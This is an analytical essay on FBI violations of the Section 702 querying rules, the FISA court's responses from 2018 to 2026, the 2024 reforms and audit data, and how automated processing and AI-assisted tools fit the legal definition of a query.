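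The review court never ruled on the most serious finding of October 2018, that improper searches had made the FBI's procedures unlawful. The FBI had to revise the procedures anyway, and the government could consider how to respond to the other defects at the same time. In September 2019 the FISC approved revised procedures that required a written statement of facts before FBI staff read the contents of search results.

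### From December 2019 to the order of September 2021

Three months later the court reported that there still appeared to be "widespread violations". The Washington Post reported that the people the FBI had searched for included a candidate for a job as a local police officer, college students in a "Collegiate Academy", potential sources, and a victim who had reported a crime.

The largest search, in August 2019, covered about 16,000 people. The published text conceals what they had in common. The Justice Department found the search justified for seven of them, but the FBI defended it for all 16,000. The court called the FBI's position "unsupportable", yet approved the procedures because the FBI was only beginning to apply the requirement to give written reasons.

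In November 2020 the court found that violations were more widespread than it had believed, but it approved the procedures again. Most of the improper searches dated from before the FBI had changed its systems and trained its staff, and the COVID-19 pandemic had prevented the Justice Department from checking much of what happened after that.

By September 2021 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had become less patient. Reviewers had kept finding searches they considered clear violations, and FBI managers had apparently kept insisting that some of the same searches were proper. The court described two of these disputes in detail.

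From at least late 2016 to early 2020, one part of the FBI regularly searched for people whom local police had named in homicide reports, including victims, their relatives and witnesses. The FBI maintained that a search for a homicide victim was likely to find evidence of a crime because the person was a homicide victim. But although a murder leaves evidence, there is no general reason to expect that evidence to be in the data the FBI searched, such as the mailbox of a foreign intelligence target.

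The other dispute concerned 133 people whom police had arrested in connection with protests and civil unrest in May and June 2020. The FBI searched for them to see whether it held any adverse information related to terrorism, though it knew of no particular link. It later argued that the arrests justified a search for evidence of crime. It also pointed to information suggesting that someone was spreading protest messages with a foreign connection, but the person who ran the search had not relied on it. If reasons found after a search could justify it, the requirement of a factual basis would do little to restrain people when they search.

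The protest search and most of the homicide searches ran against information that the FBI had obtained under parts of FISA other than Section 702, although similar homicide searches ran against Section 702 data in November 2019. The court considered the searches of non-702 information relevant because the government had said that practically the same standard applied to all of this information. A person who misunderstood the standard for one database would probably misunderstand it for the others.

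The court concluded that the government was "of two minds" about what the standard meant, and that the FBI held an "unreasonably lenient interpretation". Better training could do little while the trainers disagreed about the standard. The Justice Department had also informally told the court that future reports of violations would leave out any dissenting views from the FBI, which would have made the disagreement harder for the court to see.

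In its order, the court also questioned the FBI's figures on searches for ordinary crime. The FBI had reported about two million searches for known or presumed Americans from March to May 2021, none of them solely for evidence of a crime. The court wrote that this "strains credulity", given that the FBI is a law enforcement agency. The court gave the government until 1 November to draft clearer rules and explain how it would bring the FBI into compliance with the standard.

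### The April 2022 opinion and the figure of 278,000

In its April 2022 opinion, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described further searches concerning the attack on the U.S. Capitol on 6 January 2021. One analyst had searched raw information for 13 people suspected of taking part, to find out whether they had foreign ties. She said she had run thousands of names through FBI systems in connection with the attack and could not remember why she had included raw data for those 13. In other cases, FBI staff opened message contents without the court order that the 2018 law required, though the government reported that they made no further use of what they read.

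The court called the problems "persistent and widespread". Its opinion is best known for its report of more than 278,000 improper searches, a figure that is easy to misread.

It originated in an audit by the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, which the bureau had set up in 2020 on the Attorney General's orders. The auditors examined more than 2,000 searches that FBI staff ran between 1 April 2020 and 31 March 2021. After an initial review of the findings, the Justice Department judged that 286 of the searches were improper, at most about one in seven. The department then investigated further, and in March 2022 the government reported the much larger total.

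The twelve-month period applies only to the audit sample. The opinion gives no dates for the 278,000 improper searches, so it does not show that the FBI made that many in a year. The searches were also not all of Section 702 data. They were of "raw FISA-acquired information", which also includes business records and the results of wiretaps and physical searches of individual targets under FISA. The court did not say how many of the searches involved Section 702 data.

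It also did not explain how a sample of about 2,000 led to a total more than a hundred times as large. Batch jobs are the most likely reason, because the court discussed them immediately after giving the total and a single job can add thousands of searches. The figure counts searches rather than people, and an agent may enter one person's name, phone number and email address separately. It therefore does not show how many Americans had their messages read by the FBI, but it is still strong evidence of a serious problem.

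In April 2023 the court approved the procedures again and saw considerable improvement. Justice Department reviewers had found violations of the query standard in 1.8% of the FBI searches they audited. The same opinion describes two sensitive searches among the remaining errors. In June 2022 an analyst searched for a U.S. senator and a state senator using only their last names. The analyst had information that a foreign intelligence service was targeting them, but the Justice Department still found a violation, probably because a last name alone was too broad. In October 2022 someone at the FBI searched using a state judge's Social Security number. The judge had complained to the FBI about alleged civil rights violations by a city's police chief.

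### Why the searches went wrong

The government told the court in 2018 that the violations generally came from "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. That is plausible for many of them, since the written rules were brief and FBI managers defended searches that the Justice Department's lawyers rejected. But it does not explain the user who told reviewers that he always recorded his searches as not involving Americans, even when the facts showed otherwise. His 265 searches included identifiers for local businesses and mosques. The court had already suspected in 2018 that some staff were indifferent to the standard.

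The design of the FBI's systems made things worse. Until 29 June 2021, the system that handled most searches of raw FISA information included that information by default unless users excluded it, so some people searched it without meaning to. The FBI then changed the default to exclude it. By corrected figures, the FBI ran over a million searches of Section 702 data for known or presumed Americans from March to May 2021, 159,634 in the next three months, and 79,848 in the three after that. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court saw no apparent explanation for the drop other than this change and a similar one to another system in August.

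A large share of the earlier searches, then, were probably run without a deliberate decision to search foreign intelligence data. The change could not stop agents who deliberately chose to search that data from misapplying the standard, as the court had pointed out in its 2021 order.

Another default setting helps to explain the improbable figures on crime. The FBI's software marked a search as not solely for evidence of a crime unless the user changed the answer, so an agent in a hurry could avoid the need for a court order without thinking about it. Staff also had to give written reasons for searches. In 2018 the court had imagined an agent completing a sentence that explained why a search was likely to succeed, but the FBI instead let staff click on a broad, ready-made justification from a menu. Reviewers who later read the record learned little about the particular search.

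With batch jobs, a single bad decision could lead to many improper searches. The government had argued in 2018 that a batch could meet the standard as a whole even if the individual searches in it would not. *But the Court Misses the Larger Problem*, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recounts an example the court discussed, in which the FBI suspects that someone at a government contractor is selling classified technology and might run searches on all 100 employees. The argument has some merit, because the FBI cannot identify the suspect before searching, but it sets no obvious limit on the size of a batch. A search on 10,000 people is more likely to find something than a search on 100, so a larger intrusion would be easier to justify.

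The court thought such a search might be reasonable in the abstract, but doubted that it complied with rules that applied the standard to "each query". It did not order the FBI to stop. The 2021 guidance rejected the earlier theory, stating that "each and every identifier queried must independently satisfy the querying standard". Under that rule, an office searching Section 702 data for the 30 Americans on the ransomware list would need facts about each of them. Contact with the group might well be enough, but the office would have to know that the model had identified the contact correctly.

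Batch jobs also spread mistakes in the records. FBI staff labeled two jobs with about 68,183 terms as containing only foreigners' identifiers, although many belonged to known or presumed Americans. They also mislabeled three other jobs containing 8,217 internet domain names of known or presumed Americans who had been targets of cyberattacks. Such errors make it harder for reviewers to find searches that need checking.

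Many improper searches came from the ordinary habit of checking everything the FBI knows about a person. In the first half of 2020, FBI staff ran 697 searches for people due to visit a particular place and searched for at least 790 defense contractors who might be asked to cooperate. In June alone, they ran 330 searches for employees whom the FBI might want to recruit as sources. Those searches covered FISA data from outside Section 702, but staff also ran similar searches of Section 702 data for visitors that summer. The searches for the job applicant, the crime victim and the Capitol suspects fit the same pattern. The FBI was interested in each of these people, but that is a much weaker condition than having a factual reason to expect a match.

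The FBI had searched raw information as part of "routine baseline checks" on a person who possessed chemicals used to make explosives. Possessing the chemicals does not by itself suggest contact with a foreign target. An agent might understandably think it irresponsible not to look, and a search that finds nothing appears to do little harm. But if the seriousness of a possible crime could replace facts about contact with a foreign target, the FBI could search the data in almost any serious investigation.

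Improper searches did not always lead to improper reading. In one set of batch jobs about the Capitol attack, nobody opened any raw Section 702 information as a result. The harm is much greater when a search returns private messages and somebody reads them, but a count of violations does not separate those searches from the rest. In 2018, however, the court concluded that the FBI had probably both searched for and examined Americans' private communications on arbitrary grounds.

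### Why the court kept approving the program

After ruling against the FBI in 2018, the court approved the bureau's procedures in 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2023, mainly because the judges had to assess the FBI's likely future practice and each time had a new measure to consider. The requirement for written reasons was too recent for the court to judge in December 2019, and the pandemic had made it hard to assess in November 2020. In April 2022 the court relied on new rules, changed settings and more training. It admitted that the benefits of requiring reasons specific to each case were "not yet proven", but saw early signs of improvement.

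This reasoning is fair to an agency that is trying to correct itself. It also allows violations to continue for a long time, because evidence that the old arrangements failed always arrives after the agency has promised new ones.

The court had other reasons not to end the collection. It noted that Section 702 targets foreigners abroad, so the collection is generally less likely to pick up irrelevant information about Americans than a wiretap on a home in the United States. Ending it would also have deprived the NSA and the CIA of intelligence because of the FBI's conduct. In 2022 the court raised a more limited sanction, saying it might have to substantially reduce the number of FBI staff with access to raw data if the latest measures failed.

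Delay put less pressure on the government than one might expect, because the previous certifications and procedures stayed in force while the court reviewed the 2021 renewal. The court received the renewal in October 2021 and ruled six months later. The government also had a stay during its appeal of the 2018 ruling, and almost eleven months passed between that ruling and the approval of revised procedures.

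Critics saw this record as a failure of oversight. The Brennan Center noted in 2019 that the 2018 opinion was the fourth major ruling in ten years to document substantial violations of Section 702's privacy rules. It argued that the court should have barred batch jobs and required warrants instead of adding more record-keeping. It warned that if agents did not understand the standard, their written reasons would only document their misunderstanding. The 2021 order largely confirmed that prediction, at least while agents could pick their reasons from a menu.

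Other critics think better rules cannot solve the problem. EFF considers the surveillance itself unconstitutional, so in its view arguments over compliance miss the main point. In comments to The Washington Post in 2021, a critic at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, asked whether large-scale collection modeled on a "general warrant", which lets officials search without naming a particular suspect, was inherently prone to such violations and hard to oversee in time.

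The government has emphasized that the system detected and corrected its own mistakes. ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2018 FISA Section 702 Certifications* states that the court approved "most aspects" of that year's submission. In a statement in HSToday's *FBI Releases FISA Query Guidance*, the FBI presented its 2021 guidance as a response to incidents that Justice Department reviews had identified. This account has considerable merit. Government reviewers found the violations, the court published its criticism, and searches for Americans fell sharply after the 2021 change of settings.

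The correction was nevertheless slow. The homicide searches began by late 2016, but the Justice Department notified the court about them in May 2021. The government took almost a year to release the court's October 2018 opinion, and it did not release the September 2021 order until July 2023. Both accounts also cover only the violations that reviewers found. The court warned in 2018 that others, involving large numbers of Americans, might have gone unnoticed.

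## Records, prior approval and audits of queries after the violations

Between 2021 and 2024 the FBI changed its search software, required staff to write down their reasons for searching, and required lawyers to approve the riskier searches in advance. The 2024 renewal of Section 702 turned most of these measures into law and added others. FBI searches now break the rules much less often. The FBI also runs far fewer searches, and nobody has established how much of that decline is desirable.

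### The controls and the 2024 act

Each control was a response to a failure that reviewers, the court or Congress had identified. The dates below come from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered in the 2024 act.

| Control | Failure it answered | FBI adopted it | Status in the 2024 act |
|---|---|---|---|
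| Software leaves raw Section 702 data out of a search unless the user adds it | Staff searched the data without meaning to | June and August 2021 | Existing practice made law |
| Staff write the factual basis for a U.S.-person query in their own words | Staff chose stock reasons from a menu | Fall 2021; before the search runs since September 2023 | Existing practice made law |
| An attorney approves batch jobs | One bad decision produced thousands of improper searches | June 2021 for 100 or more searches; all jobs since September 2023 | Existing practice made law |
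| A senior official or attorney approves sensitive searches | Staff improperly searched for a member of Congress and government employees | March 2022 | Existing practice made law, with revised categories |
| Staff complete annual training | Staff misunderstood the query standard | 2022 | Existing practice made law |
| Staff lose access or face other penalties | Congress asked what consequences violators had faced | June 2023 | Existing practice made law and extended to supervisors |
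| An attorney or supervisor approves every U.S.-person query | Most such searches had no check beforehand | April 2024 | New |
| The Justice Department audits every U.S.-person query within 180 days | Reviewers saw only samples | April 2024 | New |
| Staff may not search solely for evidence of crime, with exceptions | Staff opened results without the required court order | April 2024 | New |

The FBI needed three attempts to get its requirement for written reasons for searches right. In 2021 it replaced the menu of stock reasons with a text box, but staff did not have to fill it in until just before they opened the results, and Justice Department reviewers found that some used workarounds to read the results without writing anything. Since September 2023, staff have had to write the reason before running the search.

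This rule covers only terms that the user labels as American, so mislabeling a term avoids it. One employee ran a search that met the query standard but labeled an American's identifier as foreign to skip the explanation. The same label determines whether an attorney must approve the search and whether the Justice Department is certain to audit it. One mid-sized field office has avoided the problem since June 2023 by requiring written reasons and attorney approval for every Section 702 search, including searches for foreigners. Its staff told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the lawyers could manage the work and that agents liked having "top cover".

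The 2024 act allows either a supervisor or an attorney to approve an ordinary U.S.-person query, but as of October 2025 the FBI accepted approval only from attorneys. The user enters the approver's name and the date, and the approval lasts up to 180 days. Staff may run a query without approval if they reasonably believe it could help avert a threat to life or serious bodily harm.

Sensitive searches need approval from someone more senior. The FBI's deputy director must personally approve a search for a U.S. elected official, a political appointee, a candidate, a political organization or a journalist. An attorney can approve a search for a religious organization or its prominent members. The act bars political appointees from approving sensitive searches or batch jobs, but the FBI counts only its director as a political appointee, which limits the bar's effect. Dan Bongino came from outside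 the FBI's career staff when he became deputy director in March 2025, but the bureau appointed him to a career position, so he could approve such searches.

Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director until January 2025, said he had refused several requests because of "optics" or because the FBI could get the information by less intrusive means. Nobody can check how strict he was, because the FBI records approved requests but not refused ones. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended recording both. The FBI objected that this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy, and the inspectors replied that a spreadsheet would be enough. The inspectors have the better argument, because outsiders need a record of refusals to tell a careful approver from one who approves everything.

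FBI employees face heavier penalties for repeated negligent searches. After a first negligent search, an employee loses access to FISA data until completing retraining. After a second within 24 months, an attorney must also approve all of that person's searches for at least two weeks. After a third, the FBI reviews whether the employee should keep access. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. It referred one other employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct.

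Justice Department lawyers audit the searches using logs they receive every week, though they cannot enter the FBI's systems. The FBI's internal auditors check the same searches separately. The statutory audit duty was due to end by 20 April 2026. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General urged the department to keep reviewing every U.S.-person query after that date, partly because the FBI's audit office had never been fully staffed. The FBI said it would continue working with the department on those reviews.

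### The ban on searches for evidence of crime

The ban on searching solely for evidence of a crime has two exceptions: searches that could reasonably help avert a threat to life or serious bodily harm, and searches needed to find material that the government must preserve for a lawsuit or hand over in a criminal case. If a user marks a search as solely for evidence of a crime, the software blocks it. When an attorney approves an exception, technical staff run the search and pass on the results.

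The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) notes no reports of improper searches of this kind since the act. The board is an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs for their effects on privacy. Its staff wrote the report while the board lacked a quorum to vote on it. They point out that the FBI also applies the ban to searches for foreigners, although the statute can be read as covering only Americans.

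The ban depends on the purpose of the search, so the FBI may still share evidence of ordinary crime that it finds while searching for foreign intelligence. Congress restricted why agents may search much more than how they may use what they find.

The FBI makes considerable use of the exceptions. According to the board's staff, it ran 114 searches solely for evidence of crime in the year to November 2024, and 1,081 using Americans' identifiers in the following year. The increase is probably smaller than it looks, because the later figure includes repeated searches. The 114 must also have been counted differently, since the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court counted 348 in September to November 2024 alone. FBI staff opened messages returned by 62 of those 348. The FBI said it had more material to find for criminal cases in 2025.

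### Query counts and error rates

The annual figures count distinct U.S.-person terms, so a name that an agent searches five times counts once. The FBI's reporting years run from December to November.

| Year | FBI | NSA, CIA and NCTC combined |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | about 3,800 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

The FBI's figure for 2021 was almost three million searches. Searches fell by 93% between the first and second halves of that year. The new default setting certainly helped, but the 93% overstates its effect. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board attributes nearly all the searches in the first half to several large batch jobs by one user, who was looking for possible American victims of a Russian cyber operation. In June, the FBI also began requiring attorney approval for large batches.

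Error rates also fell, though unevenly. After the 1.8% of April 2023, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's opinions reported failure rates of 4.2% in April 2024 and 1.1% that September. The court's March 2025 opinion summarized Justice Department reviews of 17 FBI field divisions, in which 171 of 19,364 searches, or 0.9%, did not meet the query standard. A separate audit of every U.S.-person query had found 31 failures among 4,732 queries, or 0.66%, by mid-March.

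The first full year of the statutory audit shows what kinds of mistakes remain. Justice Department lawyers reviewed about 9,089 U.S.-person queries from April 2024 to April 2025 and found 127 that broke some rule. Of these, 68 failed the query standard itself:

- in 37, the user had mistyped the search term;
- in 13, the search was too broad, nearly always because the user had forgotten to apply a limit, such as a date range, that the attorney had approved;
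- in 18, the user lacked sufficient facts to expect foreign intelligence.

Only about one search in 500 therefore broke the rules because someone had insufficient grounds for it, which had been the main problem before 2022. A typing error can still cause harm, since a mistyped email address may belong to someone else, but it doesn't suggest that the agent misunderstood the law. Most of the remaining violations involved a missing attorney approval, and almost half of those occurred in the first two months of the new rule.

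These figures have some weaknesses. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the department's own legal judgments and did not examine individual searches. Older rates are also hard to compare with new ones because of a counting rule that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board describes. Under that rule, two improper terms in a batch of fifty make all fifty searches noncompliant, so a few batch jobs could push up the rate for a whole year. Even so, the drop in the noncompliance rate from 9.4% of reviewed searches in 2021 to less than 1% is too large to dismiss as an effect of counting.

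The number of batch jobs is a poor guide to the number of searches, because one job can hold any number of them. The FBI ran 51 approved jobs in March to May 2022 and 5 in September to November 2024. Reviewers had linked batch jobs to tens of thousands of improper searches from 2019 to 2021, but by the time of the inspectors' report they had found only two failures of the query standard in batches run since September 2023. The 13 approved jobs in the year to November 2024 accounted for most or all of 673 searches, roughly 50 each. In the following year the FBI ran 3,486 searches in batches, about five times as many. The low number of jobs in 2024 gave no reason to expect that increase.

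Sensitive searches rose too, from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI suggested that operational need and greater familiarity with the rules might explain the increase, but it had not studied the reasons. Reviewers found few violations among these searches, so the increase may be legitimate. But the deputy director has many more requests to read, and some had already waited weeks or months.

### Why the FBI ran fewer searches

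The most favorable explanation is that the controls prevented searches that should never have happened. This fits the fall in error rates and the remaining mistakes, which are mostly clerical. It also fits the view of Justice Department reviewers, who told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General they agreed that having to write a reason probably made staff think about the standard first. The office did not try to measure the effect of any single control because the FBI had introduced so many within a few years.

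In 2023 the FBI searched for an average of about 4,750 U.S.-person terms a month. As a rough estimate, that rate would have produced about 22,000 between 1 December 2023 and 20 April 2024, when the act took effect. The actual total was only 5,518 for the whole twelve months from 1 December. Most of the drop must therefore have come before Congress required approval for every U.S.-person query, so the act cannot explain much of it.

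The 2023 changes are better candidates. The penalties began in June. In September the FBI began requiring staff to write down their reason before running a search, extended attorney approval to all batch jobs, and ended access to FISA data through the system staff had used for the large batches. Approved batch jobs fell from 11 in the summer to one in the autumn and none in the winter. FBI witnesses gave the approval rule some of the credit, but ending access through that system may have mattered as much. An agency that copied only the approval rule might see a smaller improvement.

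Agents may also now be avoiding proper searches. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses were seriously worried that staff were failing to run searches that could reveal a threat. They mentioned the long approval form, repeated questions from two sets of auditors, and fear of what some staff called "FISA jail". Many searches return nothing, so an agent may decide that the trouble isn't worth it. None of the interviewed staff who run searches said they were reluctant themselves, but they had heard about reluctance from colleagues. This is weak evidence, though people may also hesitate to tell inspectors that they avoid part of their job.

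Between 2023 and 2024, the FBI's U.S.-person queries fell by 90%, while those of the NSA, the CIA and the NCTC together roughly doubled, mostly because the NSA was working on terrorist and cyber threats. This makes it less likely that the need for such searches disappeared, and suggests that something specific to the FBI caused the fall. The other agencies' work differs from the FBI's, so the comparison cannot show how many searches the FBI should have run.

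The Justice Department also told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board of anecdotal evidence that FBI staff may be reading through raw messages instead of searching them. This would lower the number of searches without necessarily protecting anyone. An agent who reads a foreign target's whole mailbox sees messages from everyone who wrote to the target, not just the messages that a search for one American would return. A rule that makes searching harder should therefore require some record of what staff read without searching.

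The count could also have fallen because searches went unrecorded. The FBI's main system had a filter tool that ran uncounted searches until early 2025, but the tool dated from 2014, so it would explain a later decline only if staff had begun using it much more. Staff could also have mislabeled searches for Americans as foreign, which is easier to test. Reviewers who checked searches labeled as foreign found that about 0.6% used Americans' identifiers. At that rate, the FBI would have had to run more than eight million such searches a year to account for the drop of 50,000 U.S.-person queries between 2023 and 2025. With at most 2,500 people searching the data, that comes to more than 3,000 each. Some searches for Americans are probably mislabeled, but mislabeling cannot plausibly account for most of the fall.

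Most of the decline since 2021 thus probably reflects the end of accidental and bulk searching. It is unclear how much of the later decline came from caution about improper searches and how much from reluctance to run proper ones. The FBI could learn more by checking whether a larger share of its searches now returns useful intelligence, as should be the case if staff mainly dropped the weak searches.

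### The same error rate at machine scale

A failure rate of 0.66% is low for work that people do a few thousand times a year. At that rate, about 49 of the FBI's 7,413 U.S.-person queries in 2025 would have been improper. A lawyer can look into each one, ask the agent what happened and arrange retraining.

The statutory audit was possible partly because there were so few queries to review. Suppose instead that an AI system uses stored information ten million times in a year, for instance by checking each new message against lists that earlier tasks produced. At the same rate, 66,000 of those uses would be improper. If a lawyer needed ten minutes to review each of the ten million uses, a complete audit would take almost 1.7 million hours, or more than 800 people working full time for a year.

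The rate might not apply to an AI system, because it describes searches that a trained person had justified in writing and, in nearly all cases, an attorney had approved. A system that acted without those steps could do worse. It could also do better, since software can be built to avoid typing errors and to apply the approved limits every time. But its mistakes would probably be less independent of one another. A human agent who misreads the rules usually affects only that agent's own searches, whereas one wrong instruction to a model could affect every later use.

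### What a random sample can miss

Auditors who cannot check everything usually take a sample. A random sample gives a good estimate of the overall failure rate, but it can easily miss violations that cluster in one place, as the FBI's have tended to do.

One of the 17 field divisions in the court's March 2025 opinion had 46 failures in 396 searches. It ran 2% of all the searches but produced 27% of the failures. More than one in nine of its searches was improper, compared with one in 150 elsewhere. Auditors who checked a random 500 of the 19,364 searches would have seen about ten from that division, with perhaps one failure among them. They would have had a 30% chance of missing all 46 of its failures, and a single failure would have looked like an ordinary mistake. Auditors who checked every search in five randomly chosen divisions would have had a 71% chance of leaving this one out.

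A cluster of violations that does fall into the sample can instead make the measured rate higher than the rate for everyone outside the cluster. From December 2023 to May 2024, the FBI's measured rate of query violations was 5.29%, largely because one analyst misunderstood the rules. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that the rate would have been 1.61% without that analyst.

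The result of auditing batch jobs depends on whether auditors sample whole jobs or individual searches. Suppose 999 jobs contain ten proper searches each and one job contains 5,000 improper ones. Auditors who examine 50 of the 1,000 jobs at random have a 95% chance of missing the bad job, even though it holds a third of all the searches. They would almost certainly find it by examining 50 randomly chosen searches instead.

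Small clusters of improper uses are harder to find through random audits. If an AI system made ten million uses of stored data and 30 of them improperly exposed the 30 Americans on the ransomware list, a random audit of 10,000 uses would miss all 30 improper uses about 97% of the time. Auditors would have to check about 950,000 uses for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A better method is to check every high-risk search and take a separate sample from each office. The Justice Department already reviews all batch jobs, all sensitive searches and all searches solely for evidence of crime. If auditors had taken 20 searches from each of the 16 divisions that had any, 320 in total, they would have had a 92% chance of finding at least one failure in the bad division, and would have expected to find two or three. The random sample of 500 gives a lower chance and takes more work. To do the same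 with machine uses, auditors would need a log that shows which task, office and batch each use belonged to.

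## When an automated operation counts as a query

Agencies must keep a record of each query, which lets auditors check it. Auditors are much less likely to see an operation that the agency does not regard as a query. The querying rules clearly apply when an agent types a name into a search box, but less clearly when software matches, sorts or selects messages without anyone typing anything. The FISC faced an early version of this problem almost a decade before Congress required separate querying procedures.

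### The alert list of 2009

From 2006, the NSA received records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a different part of FISA. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The court let the agency search them only with numbers it reasonably suspected, based on specific facts, of being linked to certain terrorist groups. Meanwhile, NSA software compared the incoming records every day with an "alert list" of numbers that interested counterterrorism analysts, and notified the analysts of matches.

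In January 2009 the government told the court that most of the 17,835 numbers then on the list had never met the standard. The NSA had approved only 1,935 of them, or about 11%.

The government explained that NSA staff had taken the standard to cover only "archived" data, meaning the database that analysts searched, and not comparisons that software made as the records arrived. Judge Reggie Walton rejected this explanation in an order of 2 March 2009. He could not see why the court would have wanted the protection to depend on where a record was stored, particularly since the NSA decided when to archive it. For a time he required the government to ask the court's permission for each number, except when there was an immediate threat to life.

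The alert list software matched numbers and notified an analyst of any matches, two operations that later rulings treat differently. Judge Walton did not need to decide whether the matching alone would have broken the rules.

### The NSA's definition of processing

In 2023 the NSA proposed changing its rules to distinguish between preparing data and searching it. ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* describes processing as an action that makes information intelligible, or organizes it by labeling or indexing, before an analyst runs a query. Often nobody can search the data until it has been processed. A recorded phone call, for example, contains no text to search until software transcribes it.

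The formal definition appears in *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* (2026), a note in the *Texas Law Review* on AI and Section 702. Processing covers two kinds of action:

- any action necessary to convert raw Section 702 information into an intelligible form;
- any machine-initiated action designed to "identify, curate, label, or organize" the information.

The definition then excludes an action that:

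- presents information for a person to inspect; or
- without human inspection, "produces and makes affirmative use of information" for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention.

Processing is exempt from the querying rules. An action that falls under either exclusion is not processing, so it can still be a query.

The statute contains no such exemption. It defines a query as the use of terms to "retrieve" raw information, and the ruling depended largely on what that verb means. In ordinary computing language, a program retrieves a message whenever it fetches it from storage. In that sense, a program that copied every email containing the word "lathe" into a folder would be running a query, even if nobody opened the folder. The NSA's definition depends on a narrower reading, under which software retrieves a message only when it delivers it to someone or does something with it.

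Judge Rudolph Contreras accepted the narrower reading in April 2023. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the court treated everything from the search terms to the arrival of the information as one action, incomplete without retrieval. It also considered the law's purpose, which is to protect Americans from unreasonable invasions of privacy. In the court's view, the privacy concern arises when an American's information is divulged or used. Messages that software has merely made searchable are neither divulged nor used until a later query retrieves them.

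The court did not limit the querying rules to human readers. If an algorithm retrieves and analyzes messages, the privacy concern is the same as if an analyst had done so. An agency therefore can't avoid the rules just by having a model read the results.

The court applied this reasoning to a classified NSA system that automatically builds smaller datasets from a larger pool of raw messages. It held that the system ran no queries, because it did not show messages to anyone or use them. Analysts still had to submit a query under the usual rules to see anything in the smaller datasets. These datasets were also less likely than the larger pool to contain Americans' information.

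The court's Fourth Amendment analysis takes up about two pages of the opinion, by ODNI's page references, compared with fifteen on whether the change complied with the statute. The court considered processing less intrusive than human review, thought it might even increase privacy, and gave considerable weight to the government's interest in foreign intelligence. It did not explain in any detail why machine review intrudes less, or how it would weigh privacy against the government's interest if a machine ran a query.

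Two phrases in the definition could make it hard to apply. One is "machine-initiated". If an analyst tells a model to label every message about machine tools, it is unclear whether the analyst or the machine initiated the labeling. The other is "produces and makes affirmative use", which requires a program to do both. An agency could have one program produce a list of suspicious accounts and another act on it a week later. Under a literal reading, neither program would meet the definition. The court's reasoning should still cover the second program, since it uses Americans' information, but a lawyer who relied on the wording alone could conclude otherwise.

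### The CIA tool approved in 2024

A year later, the CIA brought its own tool to the court. Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*, an entry in a database of civil rights litigation, quotes the tool's purpose as "to help CIA personnel review large volumes of information efficiently". Most other details are secret. The tool processes Section 702 data as soon as the CIA receives it, but analysts benefit from this processing only if they choose to turn the tool on when submitting a query. It then returns only information related to the query's terms.

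Judge Anthony Trenga held in April 2024 that the tool's advance work was not a query. The CIA's rules, unlike the NSA's, had no separate category of processing, and ODNI (2024) states that the government proposed changes that year only to the FBI's querying rules. The court still reached the same result because the tool retrieved nothing until an analyst ran a query that complied with the rules. The exemption therefore depends more on how the court reads "retrieve" in the statute than on the NSA's wording. Another agency could presumably rely on the same reading without amending its rules.

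The published facts do not establish that the court has approved language models for searching Section 702 data. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* argues that the CIA tool probably resembles a search engine with a language model inside it, citing search-engine features described in government reports and leaked NSA documents, and reports of heavy spending on such models by the intelligence agencies. That may well be right, but the published facts also fit much older technology, because an ordinary keyword index also processes documents on arrival and returns nothing until someone searches.

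### Filters, alerts and borrowed search terms

In both the NSA and CIA systems, a person had to run a proper query before seeing any messages. The FBI's "participants" filter, which the bureau had used since 2014, instead let an employee who had already opened a foreign target's messages pick one of the people in the conversations and see only the messages involving that person. These selections were queries, but the FBI did not record them as such until early 2025.

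Suppose an agent has properly searched for the missile program's parts buyer, and the system returns 6,000 of the buyer's messages. The agent clicks on the Ohio sales manager in the list of participants, and 14 emails remain. He has typed nothing, and as he sees it, he has only narrowed what is on the screen. Yet he gets the same emails he would have got by searching that material for her email address, and that search would have required a written reason and an attorney's approval.

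The querying rules exist because picking out one person's messages is much more intrusive than having them somewhere in a large file. If lawful access to the whole collection excused a selection within it, it would also excuse most searches for Americans, because agents with access to the database are entitled to use it. There is still some case for leniency here, since the agent was already entitled to read all 6,000 messages, and without the filter he might have read many more Americans' private remarks before he found the 14 he wanted.

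Under the NSA's definition, the filter was clearly a query rather than processing, because a person started the operation and the software showed that person the results. Yet it went unrecorded for about a decade. One reason may be that "filter" sounds like a way to arrange results, and interface designers are unlikely to consider that using a button can have legal consequences. An agency would do better to examine what information each control brings up than to rely on the control's name.

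The FBI's automatic alert marked messages as empty without showing them to anyone, which looks like processing. But the mark could make the FBI keep a message for longer. This probably does not count as "affirmative use" for an investigation, for analysis or for prevention, so the mark could affect an American's message without counting as a query. Any limit on that effect would have to come from the retention rules.

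The NSA may take a phone number that was a proper search term under another surveillance authority and use it to search Section 702 data, without anyone having asked whether it is likely to find foreign intelligence there. The alert list had the same weakness, since analysts' interest in a number for other counterterrorism work did not show that the number met the standard for the phone records. If software copies terms from one program to another, it should also copy the reasons for using them, and someone still has to decide whether those reasons justify the new search.

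### The unreleased opinion of March 2026

Filters were also at issue in the court's latest ruling on the program. VPNLab's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, gives the fullest public description. The court objected that analysts could use filters to single out Americans' messages without getting approval, giving a written reason or leaving the record the law requires. It still approved the surveillance for another year.

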